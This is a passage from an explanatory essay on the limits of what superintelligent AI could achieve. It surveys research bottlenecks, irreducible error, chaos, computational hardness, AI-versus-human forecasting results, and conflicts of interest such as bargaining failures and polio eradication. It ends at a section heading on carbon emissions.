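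The elasticity makes little difference in the first column, where the speed-ups range from 3.6 to 8.2, but in the last column it determines whether there is a ceiling. Even if we measure the effects of moderately useful AI well, we will therefore learn little about what a superintelligence could do.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The best evidence on the elasticity comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they examined, with θ at about −1 in the median field. However, they measured how results varied with the people doing the research, and the effect of replacing a weak colleague with a strong one may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing people with millions of AI systems.

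Jones also points out that some enormous gains have achieved little. A calculation that takes his computer a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. This is quite strong evidence against easy substitution. An eighty-year life contains about 42 million minutes, so the computer is about 42 million times as fast. If such calculations had accounted for just 1 per cent of spending on economic research and the elasticity were 2, the formula implies that progress would have become more than 400,000 times as fast. At an elasticity of one half, the gain would have been about 2 per cent, too small to notice. The example cannot show whether the true elasticity is nearer to 0 or to 0.67, which matters because the table's ceilings for those two values are 5 and 125.

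Jones also applies his model to research in general, where about a third of spending on research and development goes on things other than labour. If all the machines and materials behind that third became infinitely productive, while people kept their present tasks, progress in his model would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need microscopes or buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

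Progress speeds up much more if AI also takes over human tasks. In Jones's example, unlimited intelligence that takes over a quarter of those tasks can make progress at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90 per cent, the maximum is 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over at least about half, so Jones concludes that a country of geniuses would fall short of tenfold if more than half of researchers' work could not be done inside a computer.

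By this formula, biology can go ten times as fast, as Amodei estimates, only if AI handles work that now accounts for at least 90 per cent of the cost if nothing can substitute for the rest, or about 68 per cent if the elasticity is one half. Both figures are high, though not absurd, for a field that depends on living things, and they assume that AI does its share at no cost. The formula allows far larger gains in mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking.

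Jones's multiples describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. The pace may fall again as the easiest discoveries run out.

He also disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about averages, arguing that slow fields pull down the total more than fast ones lift it, which he calls "averaging down". For example, a person whose heart disease is cured can still die of cancer or develop dementia. A long and healthy life requires progress against all of these diseases, so a large advance against one adds less than one might expect. How much slow fields hold back technology as a whole depends on how much the fields rely on one another, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not measure.

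### Returns that level off

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to everything an economy produces. An AI researcher and an economist, they wrote the paper partly to find out why their professions expect such different futures. They divide production into physical work, which acts on the world, and intelligence, which directs that work. More intelligence can help a car factory waste less steel, but the factory still needs steel. They also count skilled work that someone has to do in person, such as surgery and classroom teaching, as physical.

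If P is physical output and I is the output of intelligence, total output in their model is

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of physical work, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with I shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows. Total output then approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, so further intelligence adds almost nothing. They call this intelligence saturation.

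The formula does not require a low ceiling. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 and a physical weight of 0.2. If P and I both start at 1, Y also starts at 1, and unlimited intelligence raises it to about 11. With a weight of 0.35, which they also try, the limit is just under 5. They chose 0.2 to illustrate a particular path for wages, so neither limit is a forecast.

One of the two assumptions behind the saturation result is that physical inputs (P) stay fixed. This is a reasonable approximation for the near future. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, halving roughly every thirteen years. The assumption is doubtful over a longer period, because AI could design better robots, and robots could build more robots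 and factories. That would increase P and raise the ceiling with it.

Kording and Marinescu also assume that physical work and intelligence are complements. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two, so they borrow the figure for capital and labour in American manufacturing, likening capital to the physical input and labour to intelligence. The comparison is loose because factory workers also lift, carry and assemble things. When they raise the elasticity to 1.33, saturation disappears and more AI keeps raising output indefinitely.

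One argument for this view is that the spread of computers added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power grew exponentially for decades. So a huge increase in one kind of information processing can have moderate effects. But those computers could not run a laboratory or decide what to study next, and AI that could do both might relieve shortages that computers did not.

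### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

The main objection to all these ceilings is that they treat s, the share of the work that AI can do, as fixed. A superintelligence would try to raise it. It could build robots to run the experiments, replace animals with simulations, and redesign projects so that fewer steps have to wait for physical processes. A small increase in s raises the ceiling most when s is already close to 1. In the simple formula, raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the ceiling from 5 to 10, and raising it to 0.99 takes the ceiling to 100. At an elasticity of one half, the ceilings for those three values of s are 25, 100 and 10,000.

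Amodei's claim that the limits loosen over time amounts to saying that s will rise. Jones agrees that a rise would matter greatly, and he considers automating more tasks more important than becoming superb at a few. But he models what happens after AI takes over a given share of tasks, and leaves open how quickly that could happen. His ceilings therefore do not refute Amodei's claim.

The reply is that raising s is a research project with its own bottlenecks. Somebody has to build the robots, check the simulations against reality and get permission to use them. The easiest tasks tend to go to machines first, so those that remain may be the hardest to automate. New tools can also create new tasks for people. Jones cites particle physics, where computers transformed the calculations but people still do a large share of the important work.

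That record is less discouraging than it sounds, because earlier computers could not look for the next bottleneck and work on it. But an AI that can do this may still need years to remove one. For the biologist who waits for mice to age, an AI might take a week to design a test that predicts from a dish of cells whether a drug will slow ageing. Someone would then have to check the test by giving the drugs to mice and waiting two or three years. If the test worked, later projects could skip most of that wait.

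## The view that human reasoning is already close to the useful limit

Some writers doubt that a superintelligence's reasoning could improve much on what humans already do. They think trained people who work together and use computers already get most of what reasoning can extract from the information they have. If so, a superintelligence would beat us easily at a few tasks, such as chess, but only narrowly at most others.

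These writers accept that machines are faster than people, remember more and can prove theorems that the best mathematicians could not. They question how much that helps with a disease, an election or an economy.

### A ratio with an upper bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that could keep growing, like height. In a March 2026 post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio compares the skill a mind acquires with the experience it needed to acquire it. Similarly, a good gas-fired power station turns about 60 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so no invention will double its output from the same fuel. Chollet compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which changes very little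 once the ball is nearly round.

He grants that machines have other advantages, including speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from tools such as notebooks and computers.

Towell agrees that intelligence is not like height but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong about the rest. The weak point in Chollet's argument is that a limit can exist without our being near it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 1 per cent of its coal's energy into useful work, and for the next century nobody knew how far below the limit that was. We may likewise not know how far our own minds are below theirs. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, stresses how limited human language is, and therefore how limited human thought may be. If he is right, we could be missing a great deal without noticing.

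### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more testable version of the view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI has little room to beat trained people at most real tasks, because irreducible error is high and human performance is already close to it. Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no reasoning can remove, given the information available.

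Suppose that the available information gives an event a probability p, and a forecaster says q. The usual score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On average,

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term cannot be reduced, so a better reasoner can only shrink the second. If p is 0.7, someone who always says 50 per cent has an average score of 0.25. A fairly good forecaster who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and a perfect reasoner, who says 70 per cent, averages 0.21, so the fairly good forecaster has already made three quarters of the possible improvement.

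New information can lower the floor. Suppose someone discovers a clue that sorts these events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 90 per cent and one with 50 per cent. The best possible average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17. Much therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would find clues that people have overlooked, which we cannot work out from the formula.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few areas where superhuman AI could do much better than people, because people already extend their abilities with tools, including AI. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, instead of with a person working alone. They accept that chess is an exception, because human slowness matters so much there that a player can hardly do better than copy the machine's moves. But they think speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear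 reactor, they think engineers can build a narrow automatic tool and leave people in charge of the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is harder to test than it looks. They point out that one experiment measured whether AI could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly.

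### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* summarises *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, an essay by the investor Clifford Sosin. Sosin pictures our knowledge as a thin scatter of facts, with reasoning filling the space between them. In law, coding and mathematics, the rules are consistent and that space is smooth, so reasoning can get from a problem to an answer. Biology, materials and economies are complex systems, where someone has to run tests to find the answer. Sosin still expects AI to have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over time.

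Filling gaps in existing knowledge can produce accurate predictions about things nobody has observed. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his table of the elements to predict an undiscovered metal with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist found the metal, gallium, and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one had a density of 5.9. His prediction was more accurate than the first measurement, but somebody still had to find the metal to confirm it.

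Reasoning alone cannot fill some gaps in knowledge. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an essay partly argued by the AI model Claude, Raye points out that often no number of observations can distinguish one causal explanation from another. Suppose people who take vitamins live longer. The vitamins may help, or healthier people may be more likely to take them. If nobody recorded how healthy people were beforehand, a superintelligence with a billion records of vitamin use and lifespan could not tell which explanation was true. It would need to give vitamins to some people and not to others.

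### Chaos

Small errors in weather readings grow, as Amodei noted, and in a chaotic system they grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial measurements become a thousand times as accurate, the error needs about ten doublings to return to its old size, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. Ten doublings take twenty days, so a thousandfold improvement in measurement lets us see only about twenty days further. In general,

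extra days of forecast = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

Another thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by another twenty days. To predict a year further ahead, we would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the Earth. Even a perfect reasoner would need this accuracy. The same relationship helps to explain why exponential improvements in computer hardware have brought only linear gains in weather prediction, as Thorstad noted.

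The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this. Errors about a single cloud or gust double much faster than errors about a large storm, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the gains may never add up to more than a fixed total. Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within that range. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, learned from about forty years of weather data instead of solving the equations of physics. The company's researchers found it more accurate than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead, up to fifteen days.

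In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts made with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful beyond thirty days. The result suggests that the limit might be less firm than meteorologists thought.

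But Vonich and Hakim could find those starting conditions only because they knew what happened next. When they fed the same conditions into a different model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so part of the correction probably made up for faults in GraphCast. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found that a model of this kind fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so it may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

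### Searches too large to finish

Some problems are hard even when every fact is known. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to include each of 100 optional parts in a design. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible designs. A computer that checked a billion billion designs a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a million times as fast could handle only twenty more parts in the same time, just as much more accurate measurements extend forecasts of a chaotic system only a little.

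A clever reasoner would look for a method that avoids checking every design. For a large family of problems, including many forms of scheduling and planning, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some cases would take too long for any reasoner to solve, however intelligent.

This limit applies to the worst cases, and typical ones may be far easier. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. For a delivery driver, a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest is good enough. Proteins can in principle fold into an astronomical number of shapes, yet AI now predicts the structures of most of them well.

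The value of superhuman intelligence therefore depends on which kind of problems remain. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* contrasts chess endgames with move 37, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. Machines win endgames by memorising positions or looking further ahead, which becomes impossible when there are vastly more options. Move 37 looked more like intuition, which can find a good option without searching through all the others. If designing viruses or molecular machines rewards that kind of intuition, a superintelligence could produce things we do not understand, but if it is more like an endgame, greater intelligence would add little.

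### Predicting people's lives

Many social problems would be easier to solve if we could tell early who was going to need help. Kapoor's doubts about such prediction began in his doctoral research. According to the notes to a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he and Narayanan found serious errors of method in studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Once they corrected these, complex models did no better than much older statistical ones.

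The Fragile Families Challenge, led by Matthew Salganik at Princeton, is the best-known test on individuals. The organisers had data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables for each, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They withheld some of the true answers for scoring.

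On the scoring scale, 0 meant no better than guessing the average and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, but about 0.06 or less for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams used very different methods, yet they tended to get the same families wrong. We would expect this pattern if the teams lacked information rather than skill.

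In a follow-up, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Events after the child was nine had shaped some lives, and things the survey hadn't covered had shaped others. The researchers also pointed out that several thousand families are too few for a computer to learn complicated patterns.

A Danish study supports both explanations. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on national registers that detail the jobs, incomes and medical visits of about six million people. It predicted early deaths considerably better than existing methods. Much of the error that looks irreducible in a survey may therefore disappear with more data. That helps the case for AI only if people agree to the data collection, and it does not show that a better reasoner could have scored much above 0.23 with the original survey.

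### AI against human forecasters

Geopolitical forecasting is a fairer test of reasoning, because people and machines can read the same news. It is also the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest prediction.

Human forecasters differ a great deal in skill. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best records, could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. So ordinary forecasters are well short of the limit, but it is unclear how much room there is to improve on the best.

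AI reached the level of professional forecasters sooner than many people expected. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, projected that AI models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The main results since then are below. They include results from ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

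| Comparison in 2026 | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament, January to April | Professionals as a team | Humans ahead |
| Metaculus Cup, spring | Mostly individuals | Humans first and second, AI third |
| ForecastBench, July | Superforecasters | No clear difference |
| Metaculus Cup, summer | Mostly individuals | AI first, second and fifth |

The Cup results are weaker evidence than they look. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that only two of the humans and two of the AIs in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The AI that came third in the spring had fallen to 40th. In July, Metaculus users gave an AI only a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup.

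ForecastBench is more informative because it has far more questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes AI's results there as "statistically indistinguishable" from those of skilled humans. Its author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but he warns against reading too much into the Cups. ForecastBench also covers economic figures, sports and weather, so matching skilled humans overall does not guarantee matching them on wars and elections.

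Teams of people have done better than individuals. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, Metaculus's team of professionals had beaten its team of bots in every comparison up to then. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals won again in the tournament that ended in April 2026. The ten highest-scoring bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which was best.

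The prediction still stands for teams. No published comparison shows AI meaningfully outperforming a team of trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and nobody seems to have tested teams with the simple automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor also allow. For individuals the prediction has probably failed, or soon will, because an AI that matches superforecasters is well ahead of most people with some training. *AI and Its Consequences* had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor did qualify their prediction, since they were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where events someone calls 70 per cent likely do not happen about 70 per cent of the time.

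Speed seems to be most of AI's advantage in forecasting, which counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that speed is irrelevant in most areas. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines*, AI still has worse judgement than people but does in half an hour the research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

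None of this shows where the limit lies. If AI scores level off near those of the best humans, irreducible error will be the natural explanation. If they keep rising at the present rate, people were never close to the limit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that we will have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that a system trained on the past will misjudge unprecedented events, as CIA analysts did before the Cuban missile crisis. American spy planes had not flown over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. But the analysts were human, so the episode is no evidence that people are better at foreseeing the unprecedented.

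### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

In November 2026 the economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt, asking whether an AI that is superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics and coding, can easily learn everything else. His question applies to Wang's reasoning from AI's mathematics to every other field.

People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other difficult work. Hanson thinks a country might do pretty well if it taught its students only mathematics and gave the most important jobs to the best of them. The lessons would reveal which students had better brains to begin with, rather than make them good at those jobs. But a country that trained everyone in mathematics and tried to live by selling mathematical advice would stay poor. Hanson therefore bets that even a sudden leap in AI's mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy. Cunningham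 and colleagues draw a similar distinction between narrow and broad capabilities.

Hanson's argument does not settle how far performance could rise above the human level in other kinds of work. But if he is right, AI's successes in mathematics are weak evidence on that question, because mathematical answers are unusually easy to check and AI can practise finding them millions of times.

The forecasting results are some evidence against Hanson. Most of the leading AI forecasters run on general language models that nobody built for forecasting, and they improved as those models did. The evidence is imperfect because AI companies train their models on much more than mathematics, and because the best AI forecasters add software that directs the research. Hanson could also reply that reading and weighing the news is close to what language models learned to do first.

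### Gains without better reasoning

In 2025 the economics writer Noah Smith suggested that people are already near the useful limit of reasoning. He remarked that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman on mathematics but like any fairly smart person when he discusses where to have lunch. In 2026 Smith argued that AI could transform production even if it never reasons much better than we do, and he gave three ways this might happen.

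The simplest advantage AI has over people is that it can be copied. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a company can get more AI workers by building more data centres. Robots would extend this to physical work. Copying is already profitable in forecasting. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, largely because his AI could check far more questions for mispriced bets than a person has time to study. But extra copies are worth less once the best opportunities are gone. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

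AI might also capture tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but cannot fully explain. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss could write down the method, because it consists of many small tricks spread among many employees. Smith suggests that workers could wear cameras and sensors so that an AI could learn the tricks and propose improvements, which would help lagging firms and countries catch up quickly. The idea is speculative, and workers might refuse to be recorded, particularly if they expected the AI to replace them.

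Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that the world contains regularities too complex for anyone to state, which he calls "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind conversation and found few, yet language models learned to converse from examples. Economies or turbulent gases might have similar patterns. GenCast is a modest success of this sort, because it forecasts weather from learned patterns that no meteorologist could write down.

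Language may be an unusually favourable case, though. People created it so that other people could understand it, and AI has trillions of words to learn from. A government that wants to understand financial crises has perhaps a few hundred examples. If cloud laws govern these crises, AI may lack the data to find them. The Fragile Families results look like a similar case.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, Smith expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. His three routes are best read as a lower estimate that applies if Chollet is right.

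### Steering instead of predicting

Most of the limits above apply to prediction, but solving a problem often means changing what happens. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall, yet a child can keep it upright by moving her hand whenever it starts to tip.

The same is true of the chaotic example. If an error doubles every two days, it grows by about 41 per cent in one day, and greater accuracy extends the forecast only logarithmically. But someone who can measure the system every day and remove at least 30 per cent of the deviation will keep it under control indefinitely, without being able to forecast it a month ahead.

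The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) credits the Wright brothers' success to building an aeroplane that the pilot had to correct constantly. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but his aeroplane, which was meant to be stable by itself, crashed.

Steering a system requires feedback that arrives before the deviation becomes too large, so it works for aeroplanes and much less well for a cancer treatment whose results take five years. It also requires a strong enough means of acting on the system. We can measure a hurricane every few minutes, for example, but we cannot turn it. Steering an economy or a country is also difficult because it involves directing people who may not want to be directed.

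When feedback is slow, decision-makers have to know in advance what each action would do, and AI forecasters have been weakest at predicting this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect. For example, a crash might be more likely after one party wins only because voters turn to that party when the economy is already in trouble.

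## The view that the remaining problems are conflicts of interest and value

On this view, people already know what would help with most of the problems that still matter. The problems persist because people's interests or values conflict, so a superintelligence would often give good advice that nobody follows.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University, argues that problems such as hunger and climate change look intractable partly because solving them requires enormous numbers of people to stop acting in their own short-term interest. It adds that a solution would have to be effective, affordable, quick enough and "morally acceptable to all", and that there may be no such solution. But requiring that everyone find a solution morally acceptable is too strict. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s even though some of the people they vaccinated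 objected.

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a similar claim in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* about harm that AI already does. His examples include warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by software and badly paid moderators who watch violent videos to train filters to recognise them. He calls these "good old-fashioned political challenges", which people could deal with now by passing laws. Citizens can decide whether the police should use a neural network without understanding how it learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

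He is right that ending the warehouse worker's surveillance does not require a new discovery. But new knowledge sometimes changes what people can agree on, so intelligence may still help solve a political problem. How much it helps depends on what prevents agreement.

### People want incompatible things

Two sides that claim the same thing sometimes want it for different reasons. After the 1967 war, Israel held Egypt's Sinai peninsula. Egypt wanted its territory back, while Israel mainly wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Under the 1979 peace treaty, Egypt regained the whole peninsula but agreed to keep most of its forces out of the part near Israel. Greater intelligence would help in such disputes, because an AI that understood both sides could search through thousands of possible deals.

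Even when two states want the same land for the same reason, war is usually a mistake for both. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in 1995. Suppose a province is worth 100 to each of two states, the northern state has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war is worth 50 to the north (60 minus 10) and 30 to the south (40 minus 10). Any division that gives the north between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

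Overconfidence can prevent this bargain. If the north thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse anything below 70. If the south thinks its own chance is 70 per cent, it will refuse anything below 60. Their minimum demands add up to 130, but the province is worth only 100. A forecaster trusted by both sides could bring their estimates close enough for a deal, but it would need to know about weapons and plans that each side has good reason to hide.

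Some conflicts can't be settled by dividing what is at stake or compensating one side. Only one country can be the most powerful in the world, and someone who thinks abortion is murder will not drop the objection in return for a subsidy. As *The hard problems for superintelligence* puts it, values are often "starting points, not conclusions", so arguments seldom change them. Intelligence might help people live with such a disagreement, but it could end it only by changing what they want.

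### Bargains that neither side can trust

Sometimes both sides would gain from a deal, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to stop building a dangerous weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

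If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. A does better by cheating in either case, and so does B. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the deal. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If each state had a superintelligent adviser that cared only about that state, both advisers would recommend cheating. If a shared adviser told both states to keep the deal, each would still gain by ignoring it. Better reasoning would not help because neither state is mistaken about its own interests.

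A penalty of 3 every time a side cheats would make keeping the deal the better choice whatever the other side does. Cheating would bring 2 instead of 5 when the other side keeps the deal, and minus 2 instead of 1 when the other side cheats. If inspectors catch only some cheats, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 2, the most that cheating can gain. A penalty of 3 therefore needs a detection rate above 67 per cent, while a penalty of 10 needs one above 20 per cent.

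Two states with no court above them can punish each other by ending cooperation. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each values a point next year at a fraction d of a point this year. If cheating stays secret for n years and cooperation then ends for good, keeping the deal pays when

dⁿ ≥ ½

If cheating comes to light after one year, d needs to be only 0.5, but if it takes five years, d must be at least 0.87, so only fairly patient states will keep the deal.

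AI could make detecting violations of agreements faster and more reliable, for example by comparing satellite pictures with shipping records and electricity use. Better verification can make new treaties possible. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, relied on spy satellites to check the arms agreements they signed in 1972. But satellites cannot replace some inspections, and states have to agree to those. Deterrence also depends on what a state could gain by cheating. If a secret AI project could bring permanent dominance, hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter it.

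A trusted adviser is enough in a milder version of the game. If cheating on a partner who keeps the deal earned only 2 points, each state would want to keep the deal as long as it expected the other to do so. An adviser trusted by both states could then convince each that the other would keep it.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek described another obstacle in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs, such as which lorry is leaving half empty, is local and soon out of date. He argued that no central planner could gather it in time, but that prices let people use it without anyone having to gather it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

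Computers have weakened part of this argument, since a large retailer can now track its stock in thousands of shops minute by minute. A harder problem is that people may change their answers when they know how the answers will be used. For example, a farmer who expects aid in proportion to his losses has a reason to exaggerate them.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem cannot be fully solved. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately how much a second-hand bicycle is worth to them, and every value from £0 to £100 is equally likely. If both can walk away, both look after their own interests and no outsider adds money, no set of rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the bicycle more. Under the best possible rules, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least £25 higher than the seller's. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail,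 but these are the sales with the least to gain, so only 16 per cent of the total possible gain is lost.

This result applies to any mediator, however intelligent, that learns the two values only from what the buyer and seller choose to reveal. It would not apply to an AI that inferred the buyer's value from his messages and past purchases. Many people would dislike that, and some would change their behaviour to mislead the AI.

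### Disagreement about what counts as a solution

People may also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning a game of chess, where everyone can tell whether someone has succeeded.

Rittel and Webber gave street crime as an example of a wicked problem. People blame it on too few police, too many guns or too few opportunities, and each explanation points to a different remedy. A wicked problem has no natural end, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. Trial and error has lasting effects, because a city cannot build a motorway, see how people like it and then remove it without a trace. Rittel and Webber thought that a society with many different values has "no objective definition of equity",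 and that a social policy cannot be correct or false.

To illustrate this view, suppose a hospital can afford to save either ten people aged 70, who would each live another five years, or four people aged 20, who would each live another fifty. The first choice saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life, 200 against 50. A superintelligence could make these predictions more accurate, but people would still have to choose between saving more lives and saving more years.

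However, people who disagree about the ideal can still agree on many improvements. They can want fewer children paralysed by polio without first defining equity. A superintelligence might also find a treatment cheap enough to save all fourteen patients, so the hospital would not have to choose among them.

Vermaas, in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, traces the difficulty to institutions. On this reading, better administrative methods cannot resolve wicked problems, and planners should bring society into their decisions, for instance by treating public opposition as a chance to learn. A superintelligence that handed a finished plan to a ministry would still be leaving society out of the decision, even if its plan were better than earlier ones.

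### Polio: a vaccine without enough trust

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine passed a large trial in 1955, and an oral vaccine followed a few years later. When the worldwide eradication campaign began in 1988, polio still paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year in 125 countries. Recorded cases of wild polio fell to six in 2021, but in 2024 there were 99, all in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

Distrust caused some of the worst setbacks in eradicating polio. In 2003 political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria stopped vaccination because they suspected the vaccine would make girls infertile. The state of Kano suspended it for about eleven months, and the virus spread from Nigeria to countries that had already eliminated it. Laboratory tests did not settle the dispute at first because each side trusted different laboratories. Kano resumed vaccination after officials found a supplier in Indonesia,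 a mainly Muslim country.

In Pakistan, suspicion of vaccination campaigns had a factual basis. In 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination programme as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that vaccination rates fell most in districts where Islamist parties had strong support. A superintelligence could have warned the CIA that the plan might damage public health, but the agency might still have gone ahead.

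India's experience with polio is more encouraging for people who think greater intelligence would help. In 2009 the country had 741 cases, nearly half the world's total, and its last case of wild polio came in January 2011. Community workers and religious leaders helped persuade parents to accept vaccination, but a better vaccine also mattered. Nicholas Grassly and colleagues estimated that in the state of Uttar Pradesh each dose of the traditional oral vaccine protected only about 11 per cent of the children who were still vulnerable to the main strain, compared with about 30 per cent for a vaccine aimed at that strain alone. At those rates, seven doses of the old vaccine would have protected 56 per cent of children, and seven doses of the new one 92 per cent.

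The new vaccine therefore achieved more with the same number of visits to each family. A superintelligence might design one that protected nearly every child after a single dose and did not need refrigeration. It might also remove the risk that the weakened virus in the oral vaccine regains its strength and spreads. This happens rarely, but it now causes more cases of paralysis than wild polio does. Vaccinators would need less cooperation from parents and armed groups, but they would still need some.

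### Carbon emissions: a cheaper way out

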